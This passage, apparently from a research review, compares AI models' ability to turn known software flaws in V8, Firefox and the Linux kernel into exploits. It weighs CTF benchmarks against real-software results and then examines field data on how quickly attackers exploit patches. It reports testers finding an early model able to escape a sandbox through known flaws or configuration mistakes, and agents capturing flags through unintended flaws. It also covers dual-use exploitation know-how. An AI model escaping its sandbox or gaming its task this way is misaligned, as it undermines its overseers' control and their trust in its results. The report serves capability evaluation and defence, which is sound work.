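One of GPT-5.4's attacks on V8 shows how much an exploit can depend on missing mitigations. The five-line proof of concept crashed only a developer build of V8 and caused a harmless error message in the ordinary version. GPT-5.4 worked out why the error occurred and found a variation that made V8 read memory it should not have. It used this to locate other parts of the program, then gained the ability to read any of the program's memory, and finally ran its own code. When the researchers restored the mitigations, GPT-5.4 could no longer predict the addresses it needed, and the sandbox blocked the later steps.

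The successful agents mostly bypassed mitigations with techniques that human attackers had already documented, as Heelan's agents did with QuickJS. That may be changing, since GPT-6 Cyber used at least ten previously unknown techniques in a large test on Linux, according to an Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026).

### Where attempts on V8 stop

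A pass-or-fail score does not show how close a failed attempt came. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) therefore divides exploitation into 16 abilities at five levels, from running the code that the patch changed to running the attacker's own code. The agent has the patch but no PoC, and V8's usual mitigations stay on.

Lee and Brumley gave nine models three attempts per flaw, each limited to 300 turns of thinking and using a tool. The table lists how many of the 41 flaws four of the models took to each stage:

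| Stage reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the patched code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside the V8 sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Got past the V8 sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents could easily reach the right code because they had the patch. Many patches also contained the developers' own test for the flaw, which helped the agents trigger it. Xiao and colleagues had removed such tests from their Firefox trials.

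The V8 sandbox was the main obstacle. Each of the four models in the table gained some control inside it on at least 12 flaws, but Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never escaped it and GPT-5.5 escaped only twice. Mythos Preview also failed on more flaws at that stage than at any other. Once it was out of the sandbox, it ran its own code in 18 of 21 cases.

The other models' failures did not cluster at the 300-turn limit, so Lee and Brumley doubt that more turns would have solved the problem. GPT-5.5 did use one flaw to run its own code when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but it had already come close on that flaw without Codex.

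The type of flaw mattered most for the weaker models. They did best on flaws in how V8 handles WebAssembly, a compact code format for web pages, where the relevant code is fairly self-contained. They did worst on flaws in the compiler that speeds up JavaScript. These flaws often make V8 produce incorrect code without crashing, so the agent gets little evidence that it is making progress. Mythos Preview exploited both kinds.

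The public leaderboard averages the share of the 16 abilities that a model demonstrated across its attempts, as Epoch AI explains. In May 2026, Mythos Preview led with 9.90 out of 16 (62%), ahead of GPT-5.5 with 5.51 (34%), according to The Decoder. GPT-6 Astra now has the highest score, 100% for the best of five attempts, as The Hacker News reported in *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026). The benchmark can therefore no longer distinguish between the best models.

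### Unstable memory layouts

An exploit often has to place data in a particular part of memory or know where something already is. These locations change from one run to the next, partly because the system randomises them and partly because the program's other work affects how memory is laid out. An attack that succeeds once may therefore fail the next time.

ExploitBench runs each submission three times with different memory layouts and counts an ability only if the submission demonstrates it every time. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that contained a fixed memory address. Some agents had guessed the address, and others had copied it from an earlier run. None of these submissions received credit for an ability that depended on the address.

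Layouts are even less predictable in the Linux kernel, where all running programs share some memory. According to Wang and colleagues, kernel exploits are also hard because many kernel flaws depend on timing that the attacker can't fully control, a small change in how someone built the kernel can require a different attack, and a crash leaves little information about what went wrong. Even without mitigations, Mythos Preview exploited 6% of the kernel flaws in ExploitGym, compared with 21% of those in ordinary programs and V8. GPT-5.5 exploited 11% of the kernel flaws.

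Reliability matters to real attackers because they may get only one chance, since a failed attempt can crash the victim's program and alert the defenders. ExploitGym does not measure reliability, because an agent can reset the target after each failure and needs to capture the flag only once. An exploit that worked one time in ten could pass ExploitGym, but v8CTF requires a success rate of 80%.

However, AI agents can sometimes produce very reliable exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit that Mythos Preview wrote for CVE-2023-6702, the flaw behind the second v8CTF submission. The public exploits for this flaw depended partly on chance, but the model's worked nearly every time. Seunghyun Lee of ExploitBench had once discussed the approach the model used with the person who wrote the v8CTF exploit, and they had dismissed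 it as too complicated.

Even Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench leaves out some of the work needed for a real attack. It does not test whether an exploit works when the attacker is unsure which version the victim is running, or whether the exploit can avoid detection by security software.

### No promised solution

Wang and colleagues have no working exploit for many of their 898 flaws, so some may be impossible to exploit. People had already exploited the benchmark's kernelCTF flaws, but the benchmark also includes crashes found by automated testing, and these crashes are often less useful to an attacker. Within V8, agents succeeded more often on flaws that people had reported than on those a fuzzer had found.

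The highest possible score is therefore unknown. In the original tests, the models together exploited 239 flaws, or 27%. GPT-6 Cyber's later score of 48.5% suggests that at least about half are exploitable, so the earlier models must have failed on many exploitable flaws.

Some agents gave up too soon. Opus 4.7 exploited only seven flaws, while the older Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on each task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. The researchers read the records and found that Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped after deciding that the flaw was not exploitable. They may sometimes have been right, but Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws in the same set, so some of these judgements were almost certainly wrong. Someone solving a CTF task would know to keep trying, because the task is designed to have a solution.

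In a second version of ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley used a program to remind agents to submit their partial results, urge them to continue if they stopped early, and warn them when they were running out of turns. With these reminders, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the V8 sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, but it still never escaped the sandbox to run its own code. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 16 flaws instead of 18. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with the reminders than without them, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors.

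The choice of flaws also strongly affects the score. With mitigations on, Mythos Preview exploited 44% of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench, compared with at least 9% of those in ExploitGym. ExploitBench provided the patch and allowed three attempts, which explains some of the difference. But its flaws also came from a public list of V8 exploits, whereas ExploitGym included many fuzzer crashes that nobody had shown to be exploitable. An attacker choosing among recent patches faces both kinds of flaw and has to decide which are worth the effort.

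OpenAI's Linux test shows the same uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 kernel flaws and exploited 948 of them (55%), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol exploited only 166 with the same system. A model's failure is therefore weak evidence that a flaw is harmless, since a better model may succeed a few months later. The run that produced the 948 exploits cost $1.2 million, or nearly $1,300 per exploit, according to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*. That includes finding and patching the flaws, so exploitation alone cost less.

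### Success through another flaw

Agents in ExploitGym often captured the flag without using the vulnerability they were given. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but only 157 counted as successes. GPT-5.5 captured 210, of which 120 counted.

Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw near the assigned one and switched to it. More rarely, it decided that the assigned flaw was not exploitable and searched the program for another, sometimes by writing its own fuzzer. Opus 4.7 had often stopped once it decided that a flaw was not exploitable.

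The relevant number depends on the attacker's target. Each task uses an old version of a program, which contains all the flaws that developers have fixed since. A computer that nobody has updated for years is similar, so the flag count is a good guide to how vulnerable it is. A computer that has missed only the latest update has fewer known flaws, so an attacker is more likely to need either the flaw in the latest patch or a zero-day.

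The count of intended successes may also be slightly too high for Mythos Preview. In a check against human experts, an AI judge based on Claude wrongly accepted two of 28 exploits that had used an unrelated flaw. A judge based on GPT-5.5 made no mistakes, but only the Claude judge assessed Mythos Preview. At the same error rate, about five of the 157 successes counted as intended would actually be unintended.

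Lee and Brumley raise a separate objection to the flag itself. In ExploitGym, a helper program on the target prints the flag, and an agent can sometimes start that program without gaining as much control as an attack on a real browser would require. ExploitBench instead requires the agent to run its own code in the part of V8 that handles the web page. This check is closer to a real attack but works only for V8, while a flag works on almost any target.

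Success checks for PoCs can also be too strict. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEC-bench Pro*, asked agents to trigger 344 flaws in V8, Firefox's SpiderMonkey and the Linux kernel. The best agent, based on GPT-5.5, succeeded on 58%. The researchers found that automatic rules accepted some wrong answers and rejected some right ones. CyberGym's rule, for example, rejects any PoC that also crashes the patched version, even though the PoC may trigger the same flaw in a way the patch failed to block.

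Such a rejected PoC would be more valuable to an attacker than an accepted one, because it also works against people who have installed the update. The first fixes for a serious flaw can be insufficient, as Kim discovered with Copy Fail. Anyone who checks for success by comparing versions should examine inputs that crash both before discarding them.

### The difficulty shared with CTF tasks

CTF tasks and n-day attacks involve much of the same technical work. In both, the attacker has to turn a small memory error into the ability to read memory, then change it, and finally run code, testing each step on a private copy of the target. Some techniques also pass from one to the other. One of the documented methods that ExploitGym's agents used to escape the V8 sandbox had appeared earlier in v8CTF and in PlaidCTF, an ordinary hacking competition.

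Lee and Brumley are more sceptical, describing CTF tasks as constructed puzzles with known solutions, from which little can be learned about attacks on production software. This objection is fair for small targets with weak defences, but it applies less to a competition task built on a current version of V8, where the solver faces the same sandbox as a real attacker. Mitigations therefore distinguish hard CTF tasks from easy ones as much as they distinguish real software from CTF tasks. The same is true of unstable memory layouts, since a designer can require an exploit to work repeatedly, as Google does.

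It is harder for a CTF to reproduce the uncertainty about whether a solution exists. An n-day attacker has to decide how much time to spend on each patch without knowing whether it will lead to a working exploit. A designer could test this by mixing unsolvable tasks in with the others and scoring agents on how they divide their time, but ordinary CTF scores do not measure it. The decision matters less to an attacker who can afford to try every patch, and at the prices in these experiments, a well-funded attacker often could.

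## Whether capture-the-flag scores predict n-day results

If CTF tasks and n-day attacks involve much of the same technical work, a model's CTF score should predict its n-day results. Psychologists call this property of a test predictive validity. A university entrance exam has it if applicants with higher marks later do better in their courses.

CTF scores might rank models correctly but give a misleading idea of how often each would succeed against real software. A low score might also reliably indicate that a model would fail, even if a high score is uninformative. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by giving a large group of models both CTF and n-day tasks under the same conditions, so the published scores allow only a rough comparison.

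### Four models with both kinds of score

Cybench is a benchmark of 40 CTF tasks from four hacking competitions. In April 2026, Anthropic published Cybench results for four models that people have also tested on known flaws in real software:

| Model | Cybench (35 CTF tasks) | CyberGym (1,507 flaws) | ExploitGym (898 flaws) | Firefox patches (18 flaws) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 51% | – | 0 |
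| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 65% | – | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 67% | 15 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | 83% | 157 | 8 |

The first two columns come from Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Mythos Preview and from *Section 3*, which summarizes the card's charts. CyberGym measures how often a model triggers a flaw from a written description. The ExploitGym column, from Cheng and colleagues, counts exploits developed from a working PoC. The last column, from trials by Xiao and colleagues, counts exploits developed from a patch.

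Apart from ties, the models rank in the same order in every column. This is weak evidence that capture-the-flag scores predict n-day results, because there are only four models, all from one company. Newer and larger models also tend to be better at almost everything, so a chemistry exam might well have ranked these four in much the same order. A rank correlation based on four models, two of them tied on Cybench, would suggest more precision than the data have.

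The scores are also less exact than they look. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 scored 93% on 37 Cybench tasks and Opus 4.5 scored 79%. It later found that its grader had rejected some correct answers. The April figures, on 35 tasks, were seven points higher for Opus 4.6 and ten points higher for Opus 4.5. By comparison, the two models are only 11 points apart. According to Epoch AI, Opus 4.6's CyberGym score has also changed, from 67% to 74%.

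### The ceiling effect

Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview score the same on Cybench, but Mythos Preview exploited ten times as many flaws in ExploitGym and eight times as many in Firefox. The Cybench scores are equal because of a ceiling effect. Once a model solves every task in a test, a better model can't score higher.

The Firefox trials have the opposite problem. The three weaker models exploited zero, one and one of the 18 flaws, too few to tell them apart, although their Cybench scores range from 89% to 100%. The trials therefore distinguish only between models that have no Cybench tasks left to solve. Measuring how well one test predicts the other would require models that both tests can tell apart, and there are almost none.

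Anthropic called Cybench saturated in February 2026, when Opus 4.6 solved every task at least once in 30 attempts. By April, Mythos Preview had saturated nearly all of the company's CTF-style tests, and Anthropic was considering whether to keep reporting them. It thought CyberGym and work on real code were better guides to a model's ability. The July system card for Opus 5 listed five cybersecurity evaluations, and Cybench was not among them. The contents list of OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 still included a section on CTF challenges, alongside CVE-Bench and tests on simulated networks.

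CyberGym also became saturated soon afterwards, so Anthropic dropped it from the system card for Mythos 5.1. Saturation therefore depends more on how hard a test is than on whether its flaws are real. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on CyberGym, according to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*, only slightly less than Mythos Preview. But in the main ExploitBench test, Mythos Preview often managed to run its own code, while GPT-5.5 never did.

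A test can also stop separating models well below 100%. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and suspects that the practical limit is below even 95%. In an internal Anthropic evaluation, models search fully patched open-source programs for new flaws. Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 were almost indistinguishable by how often they caused a memory error, which each did in 79% or 80% of trials. But Mythos 5.1 took control of what the program did next on 17 targets, Mythos 5 on 13 and Opus 5 on only four.

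### When the rankings disagree

The best-known mismatch between CTF scores and n-day results involves GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on 95 CTF tasks at four levels of difficulty. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on a range of these tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview did better.

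Some of this disagreement may come from mixing up versions of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that several comparisons had used an early version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, whereas the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. If AISI's CTF results came from the early version, the disagreement may not be real.

The content of the tasks is another possible reason. AISI's advanced tasks include breaking encryption and unpacking disguised malware as well as exploiting memory errors, according to The Decoder. Someone who starts from a browser patch may never need to break a cipher. Of the 49 CTF tasks for which Anthropic gave Opus 4.6's results by category, 18 were about cryptography and only seven were about taking over a vulnerable program, the category closest to exploiting an n-day. A CTF score would probably predict n-day results better if it included only that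 category.

Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama tested that category in *Poster*, using 28 tasks from competitions held between September 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5.3 solved 16 of them and Opus 4.6 solved 11. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.3's successor, GPT-5.4, exploited 54 flaws and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. The hard, recent CTF tasks therefore pointed towards a difference that Opus 4.6's perfect Cybench score could not show. The evidence is thin, since a gap of five tasks out of 28 could be chance and GPT-5.3 itself was not in ExploitGym.

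Rankings can also depend on behavior that has little to do with hacking. In July 2025, Peters, in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, found that OpenAI's small model o4-mini did slightly better than Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of tasks, some of which were CTFs. Peters gave each model only one attempt per task and thought chance was the most likely explanation for o4-mini's lead. On CyberGym, o4-mini reproduced only 2.5% of the flaws, while even the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash reproduced 4.8%. Wang and colleagues read the records and found that o4-mini often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, which ended the task early.

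### Known flaws and new ones

CyberGym offers a small test of a related question, whether success at reproducing known flaws predicts success at finding new ones. GPT-5 reproduced 22.0% of the benchmark's known flaws and GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.4%. When Wang and colleagues used both models to search for zero-days, GPT-5 found 22 and GPT-4.1 found seven, including four that both models found. They concluded that CyberGym was a reliable proxy for real-world ability.

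Two models are too few to support that conclusion, since even an irrelevant test would put them in the right order half the time. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1 on CyberGym with minimal reasoning, and its benchmark score agrees with the zero-day result only at the high reasoning setting, which the zero-day test also used. A developer who tested a model at a low setting could badly underestimate what an attacker could do with it at a high one.

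Outside testers examined whether an early version of Mythos Preview could escape from a sandbox. They found it highly capable of doing so when it could use a known vulnerability or a configuration mistake. In a harder test, with a properly configured sandbox and up-to-date software, it found no new way out. One would expect these results if a high CTF score is better evidence about n-days than about zero-days, although the testers did not design the two tests as a comparison.

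### Success rates on CTFs and on real software

CTF scores are a poor guide to how often a model will succeed at n-day exploitation. Opus 4.6 solved every Cybench task and five of Anthropic's seven tasks on taking over a vulnerable program, but it exploited only 1.7% of the flaws in ExploitGym. Excluding the flaws that can't be exploited makes little difference. ExploitGym's makers told Epoch AI they thought 60–70% of the flaws could let an attacker run code with the mitigations off. If the true figure is 65%, Opus 4.6 exploited 2.6% of the exploitable flaws and Mythos Preview 27%.

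The number of attempts explains part of the gap. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 up to 30 attempts at each of the seven tasks and counted one success as a solve, while ExploitGym allowed only one attempt. OpenAI counts a CTF task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. The rest of the set-up also matters. According to Machine Heart, GPT-5.5 scored 26% on ExploitGym in OpenAI's later figures, about twice its score in the original test.

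The type of target seems to matter more than whether somebody built it as an exercise. GPT-5.3 solved 57% of the tasks in Fujiwara and colleagues' CTF set, which all involved attacking compiled programs. GPT-5.3-Codex, probably the same model or a close relative, succeeded on 90% of CVE-Bench's real web applications without being given a description of the flaw. A high CTF score may therefore be roughly the right estimate of the success rate on websites, but it is far too high for operating systems. Opus 4.6 solved three of the six CTF tasks that involved the Linux kernel, whereas even Mythos Preview exploited only 6% of the kernel flaws in ExploitGym.

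Although the success rates differ, models tend to fail at similar points. Fujiwara and colleagues had two experts read the record of each failed attempt and identify the last stage the agent had completed:

| Stage reached, out of 28 CTF tasks | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Found the flaw | 27 | 26 |
| Triggered it | 26 | 26 |
| Learned the program's random memory addresses | 15 | 18 |
| Captured the flag | 11 | 16 |

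Both agents found and triggered nearly every flaw, but then often failed to find the memory addresses they needed. In one task, GPT-5.3 gained control over which instruction the program would run next, but the program crashed because the agent had skipped finding an address to send it to. In other tasks, triggering the flaw silently damaged the program's records of its own memory, and the agent kept repeating an attack that could no longer work.

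Models also get stuck after triggering flaws in real software, as Opus 4.8 did with Windows, and randomized memory addresses helped stop GPT-5.4's attack on V8. The main difference from CTF tasks is that real targets have further obstacles, such as V8's sandbox. The share of CTF tasks in which a model gets past randomized addresses might therefore predict n-day results better than its total score does, but nobody has tried using it that way.

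### What a low score rules out

Arguing that a model can't carry out real attacks because it fails CTF tasks assumes that those failures predict failure on real targets. Anthropic described its tasks on taking over vulnerable programs as "rule-out evaluations". It reasoned that real systems are usually more complex than CTF targets and get frequent updates, so a model that cannot reliably solve the CTF tasks is unlikely to be much help in a real attack.

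This is sensible for a model that repeatedly fails easy tasks, but failures on hard tasks are less conclusive. Neither agent in Fujiwara and colleagues' study solved any of the three tasks involving JavaScript engines. Yet Opus 4.6 exploited a Firefox flaw, and GPT-5.2, which is older than GPT-5.3, succeeded in all of Heelan's QuickJS scenarios. The hardest scenario took over three hours, whereas the CTF agents had one hour per attempt.

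When Fujiwara and colleagues doubled the time limit for the unsolved tasks, Opus 4.6's total rose from 11 to 16 and GPT-5.3's from 16 to 23. On eight of the hardest tasks, the success rate per attempt rose from 2% to 26% when they gave the agents the records of their own earlier failures. An attacker can easily do both, so an evaluator who wants to rule out an attack has to allow at least as much time and as many retries as the attacker would.

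Peters' study of task length allowed models one attempt per task and no more than 25 uses of a tool, and some of their failures probably reflected those limits. The best models of mid-2025 succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a human expert an estimated six minutes, and this length had been doubling about every five months. On that trend, it would have reached about 15 minutes by February 2026. But by then Opus 4.6 was succeeding in 93% of its attempts at Cybench tasks, which had taken the first human teams to solve them between two minutes and 25 hours.

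A low score can also mean that a model refused. *CyberBench*, a benchmark run by the company Vals AI, asks models to find and fix flaws and counts a refusal as a failure. In November 2026, it listed GPT-6 Astra at 41%, far below the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna at 76%. GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, so it almost certainly had the ability. Opus 5.5 ordinarily scored 55%, but it scored 75% in an entry marked "CVP", which appears to refer to Anthropic's programme for giving approved security workers fewer restrictions. These low scores are evidence about safeguards, and an attacker who got around the safeguards would have a much more capable model than the scores suggest.

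### Known flaws in the training data

One objection to all these comparisons is that the models may have seen the answers. CTF players publish their solutions and researchers publish accounts of old vulnerabilities, so both can end up in training data, a problem known as contamination. Peters considered contamination nearly certain for many of the CTF tasks in the study, and also caught models searching the web for published solutions.

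Irregular's *FrontierCyber* argues that success on a known flaw can "mix reasoning, adaptation, exploit development, and recall", and that a score does not show how much each contributed. Irregular accepts that tasks built on known flaws still involve real work, since the model may have to build the system, reach the vulnerable code and adapt an exploit to it. Its main objection is that they do not measure the ability to find unpublished flaws.

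Contamination also makes it harder to judge whether CTF scores predict n-day results. If newer models were trained on more CTF solutions and more old exploits, their scores on both kinds of test will rise together, even if skill at one is unrelated to skill at the other.

One way to look for the problem is to compare a model's success rates on flaws from before and after its training data ends. Wang and colleagues did this on CyberGym and found no significant difference for any of four models. Three did slightly better on the newer flaws. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, but it reproduced only eight of the 142 newer flaws, too few to show whether the drop was real. Pu and colleagues also found no significant difference in a similar test on Linux flaws.

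A better remedy is to use only recent flaws. Fujiwara and colleagues did this with CTF tasks, and Xiao and colleagues did it with patches. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 attacks against smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency), all reported after every model's training cutoff. Mythos Preview found a way to steal money from every contract. These results show that models can succeed without having seen the answer, but old benchmarks may still be contaminated. GPT-6 Astra scored much lower on newer V8 flaws than on ExploitBench, which suggests that some of them are.

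Contamination matters less when the target software is out of date. Against a server that nobody has updated for three years, an exploit the model remembers is as useful as one it works out, so an old benchmark may describe that threat quite well. Recall doesn't help an attacker who starts from yesterday's patch, so only scores on recent flaws are a fair guide to that threat.

### Tests without a known solution

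To address both saturation and contamination, Irregular's FrontierCyber tests models on real, current systems, including phones, routers, databases and web services. It keeps the CTF format, with a fixed starting point, a fixed goal and a hidden flag in each challenge, but nobody has planted a flaw and the model is not told where to look. In one challenge, the model starts from an app without special permissions and has to copy a file from a phone's downloads folder. In another, it can only send the phone a text message.

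Since nobody knows the solution in advance, Irregular has to estimate how hard each challenge is before the test and revise the estimate afterwards. It also plants markers that reveal partial progress. For example, it installs an app with a unique name on a phone. If that name appears in the output of a model that should have access only to the browser, the model has probably got information from outside the browser. Irregular reports that models have completed some challenges and found new vulnerabilities, including several that together gave access to private data on a phone.

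FrontierCyber also includes some old versions of software with known flaws, which Irregular labels separately because they test a different ability. Evaluators could compare a model's n-day and zero-day results under the same rules and with the same kind of flag. They would have to test all the models at about the same time, because a zero-day challenge becomes an n-day challenge once somebody publishes the flaw.

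## What field data say about the time from patch to attack

In the June 2026 trials, Claude Mythos Preview turned some patches into exploits in less than a day. A real attacker also has to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, so the first attack may come much later than the first exploit. For years, security companies have tried to measure the time from patch to first attack. Their best-known average has fallen from two months to less than zero, mostly for reasons other than attackers getting faster at exploiting patches.

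### How fast attackers were before AI

Xiao and colleagues give three figures for the years when people wrote exploits by hand. In 2017, WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft's patch. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in Citrix networking equipment, took about two weeks to appear. In a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, a security company that investigates break-ins, 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit.

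The WannaCry and Citrix figures measure different things, because the first ends with a large attack and the second with the publication of an exploit. The Mandiant figure appears to be reversed. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) examined 60 vulnerabilities from 2018 and 2019. Attackers first exploited 25 of them (42%) after the patch came out. They exploited 12% of the 60, or about seven, within a week of the patch and another 15%, or about nine, within a month. Attackers therefore exploited about 16 of the 25 n-days within a month.

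Two of the flaws came under attack within hours of the patch. For nine others, including flaws in the website software Drupal and the file archiver WinRAR, Metrick and colleagues found signs of attacks within two days of somebody publishing a PoC or exploit. This fits the view that writing the exploit was often the slow step, since attackers moved quickly once somebody else had done it. But Metrick and colleagues also found that published code did not always make attacks faster or more likely.

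### Why the average can be negative

Mandiant's mean time to exploit fell from 63 days for 2018 to 32 days for 2021 and 2022, five days for 2023, −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 days for 2025. The figures for 2021 to 2023 come from Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, and the rest come from its *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Mandiant's announcement of its annual report, also gives −7 days.

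The mean is negative because it includes zero-days. If attackers first used a flaw 20 days before the patch, it counts as −20. Those attackers cannot have learned about the flaw from the patch, so their speed has nothing to do with patch diffing. An invented example with ten flaws a year shows how much this matters:

| Invented example | Zero-days | N-days | Mean time to exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
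| Year 1 | 5 flaws, each exploited 20 days before the patch | 5 flaws, each exploited 30 days after it | 5 days |
| Year 2, more zero-days | 8 flaws, 20 days before | 2 flaws, 30 days after | −10 days |
| Year 2, faster n-day attackers | 5 flaws, 20 days before | 5 flaws, on the day of the patch | −10 days |

Nobody could tell from the mean alone whether n-day attackers had become faster. The second and third rows have the same mean, but in one of them attackers went from taking a month to taking less than a day, while in the other they are no faster than before.

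The actual share of zero-days did rise, from 58% of the flaws in the 2020 analysis to 70% in 2023. Mandiant counted 97 zero-days and 41 n-days for 2023, according to matthewnichols (2024), in *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, a post on Google's security forum.

A few very long attacks can also move the mean. A study quoted in Schneier on Security's *Studying Zero-Day Attacks* (2012) found that zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before the flaw became public. If one of the five zero-days in Year 1 had been exploited 312 days before its patch instead of 20, the mean would have dropped from 5 days to about −24.

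### N-days by themselves

Leaving out the zero-days gives a very different picture. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* reports how quickly attackers exploited the n-days of 2023, which makes it possible to compare them with those in the 2020 analysis:

| Share of n-days exploited | 2018–19 (25 flaws) | 2023 (41 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| Within a week | 28% | 29% |
| Within a month | 64% | 56% |

Over the same period, Mandiant's mean time to exploit fell from 63 days to five. But attackers who started after the patch were about as fast in 2023 as they had been five years earlier, at least in the first month.

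Very late attacks became rarer. In earlier years, at least a quarter of the exploited flaws went more than six months before anyone saw an attack, but only two of the 2023 n-days did. Part of this change is probably due to which flaws were counted. The 2020 analysis included flaws from 2010 and 2012 that attackers first exploited in 2019, whereas the later one covered only flaws disclosed in 2023. Adding one flaw with a nine-year delay to a sample of 60 would raise the mean delay by about 55 days. It is unclear whether Mandiant's 63-day figure included such cases.

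ReliaQuest's figures for 2023 suggest a somewhat faster pace. The company excluded zero-days and found that attackers exploited 41% of the remaining flaws within a week of disclosure and 55% within two weeks. The mean was 24.5 days because attackers took more than three months to exploit a few of the flaws. Even without zero-days, then, the mean is a poor guide to how long a defender has.

### Different clocks

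Published figures for 2025 range from less than zero to four months. Mandiant's mean was −7 days. The security company Flashpoint reported a mean of 44 days, according to TechRadar's *Forget zero-days*. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, gives a median of 5 days and a mean of 28.5 days. VulnCheck, which tracks exploited vulnerabilities, gives a median of 120 days.

Much of the disagreement comes from companies measuring different intervals. Mandiant measures from the patch to the first known attack. VulnCheck measures from the release of the flaw's CVE entry. Rapid7 measures from publication to the date CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which may be some time after the first attack. CISA publishes the date of the listing but not the date of the attack.

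Some researchers measure the time to the first public exploit instead. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, studied about 11,000 public exploits and found that half had appeared within a month after the patch, with a mean of 37 days. These figures predate current AI models, and a new count would be hard to compare with them. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws with 2025 CVE numbers, but much of the growth that year came from AI-generated code, some of which did not work. Attackers can also keep their exploits private. About a third of the flaws used in ransomware attacks in 2025 still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

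The most dramatic figures come from Zero Day Clock, a website that combines several lists of exploited flaws. In March 2026 it showed the time to exploit falling from 2.3 years to 1.6 days in eight years. jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026), written by a maintainer of Flashpoint's vulnerability database, VulnDB, disputes this. The site defined its measure both as the time until an attack and as the time until an exploit was available. It also relied on CVE dates, which can be years later than disclosure. Hardly anyone was systematically recording attacks in 2018, so the early figures depend on evidence pieced together afterwards. VulnDB competes with the site's data sources, but anyone can check these objections against the site's explanations.

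The counts are just as uncertain. The site listed 320 zero-days for 2024, while VulnDB listed 89. A database that uses CVE dates will record an n-day attack as a zero-day if the attack happens after developers announce the flaw but before its CVE entry comes out.

The site groups flaws by the year in their CVE number, so its method would produce a falling trend even if attackers never got any faster. Suppose attackers always exploit a third of flaws after 10 days, a third after 100 days and a third after 1,000 days. By March 2026, all the attacks on flaws from 2018 have happened, and the mean is 370 days. For flaws from 2026, only the 10-day attacks have happened, so the mean is 10 days. The mean for 2026 will rise as the slower attacks happen.

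### A better measure

To find out whether attackers have become faster at exploiting patches, researchers would have to leave out zero-days, start the clock when the fix becomes visible, and follow every flaw for the same length of time. For a period of t days, they would calculate

S(t) = (flaws first exploited within t days of the fix) ÷ (all flaws fixed at least t days ago),

with both counts excluding flaws that attackers had used before the fix. Comparing S(1), S(7) and S(30) from year to year would show whether attacks were coming sooner. Including flaws that nobody has exploited matters too, because otherwise a year with many harmless patches looks the same as a year with few.

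For open-source software, the time to attack should be counted from when developers publish the changed code, which may be weeks before the release. Counting from the CVE date would leave out most of the head start that attackers had with Copy Fail. Flashpoint has some of the necessary data, but only paying customers get them. It records eight dates for each vulnerability, including disclosure, the first public exploit and the first known attack.

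Even this measure would not isolate AI's effect on exploit development. Researchers would also need to know when an attacker first had a working exploit and how they made it. Attack traces usually show which flaw the attacker used, but not whether a person or a model wrote the exploit.

### Exploitation in 2025 and 2026

VulnCheck's data are the closest public approximation because they show how the delays are distributed. In 2025 the company found the first evidence of attacks on 884 vulnerabilities. Garrity (2026) reports in *State of Exploitation 2026* that attackers had exploited 28.96% of them on or before the day their CVE entries came out, up from 23.6% in 2024, but that the timing in the two years was otherwise "highly consistent".

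The 29% includes some flaws that were not zero-days. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that these had appeared in public advisories first and received a CVE number only after attackers had used them (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*).

The share then fell back to 23.43% in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). Over the same period, the median time from CVE publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 to 80 days. VulnCheck describes this as faster exploitation, but the full distribution is less clear:

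| First evidence of an attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
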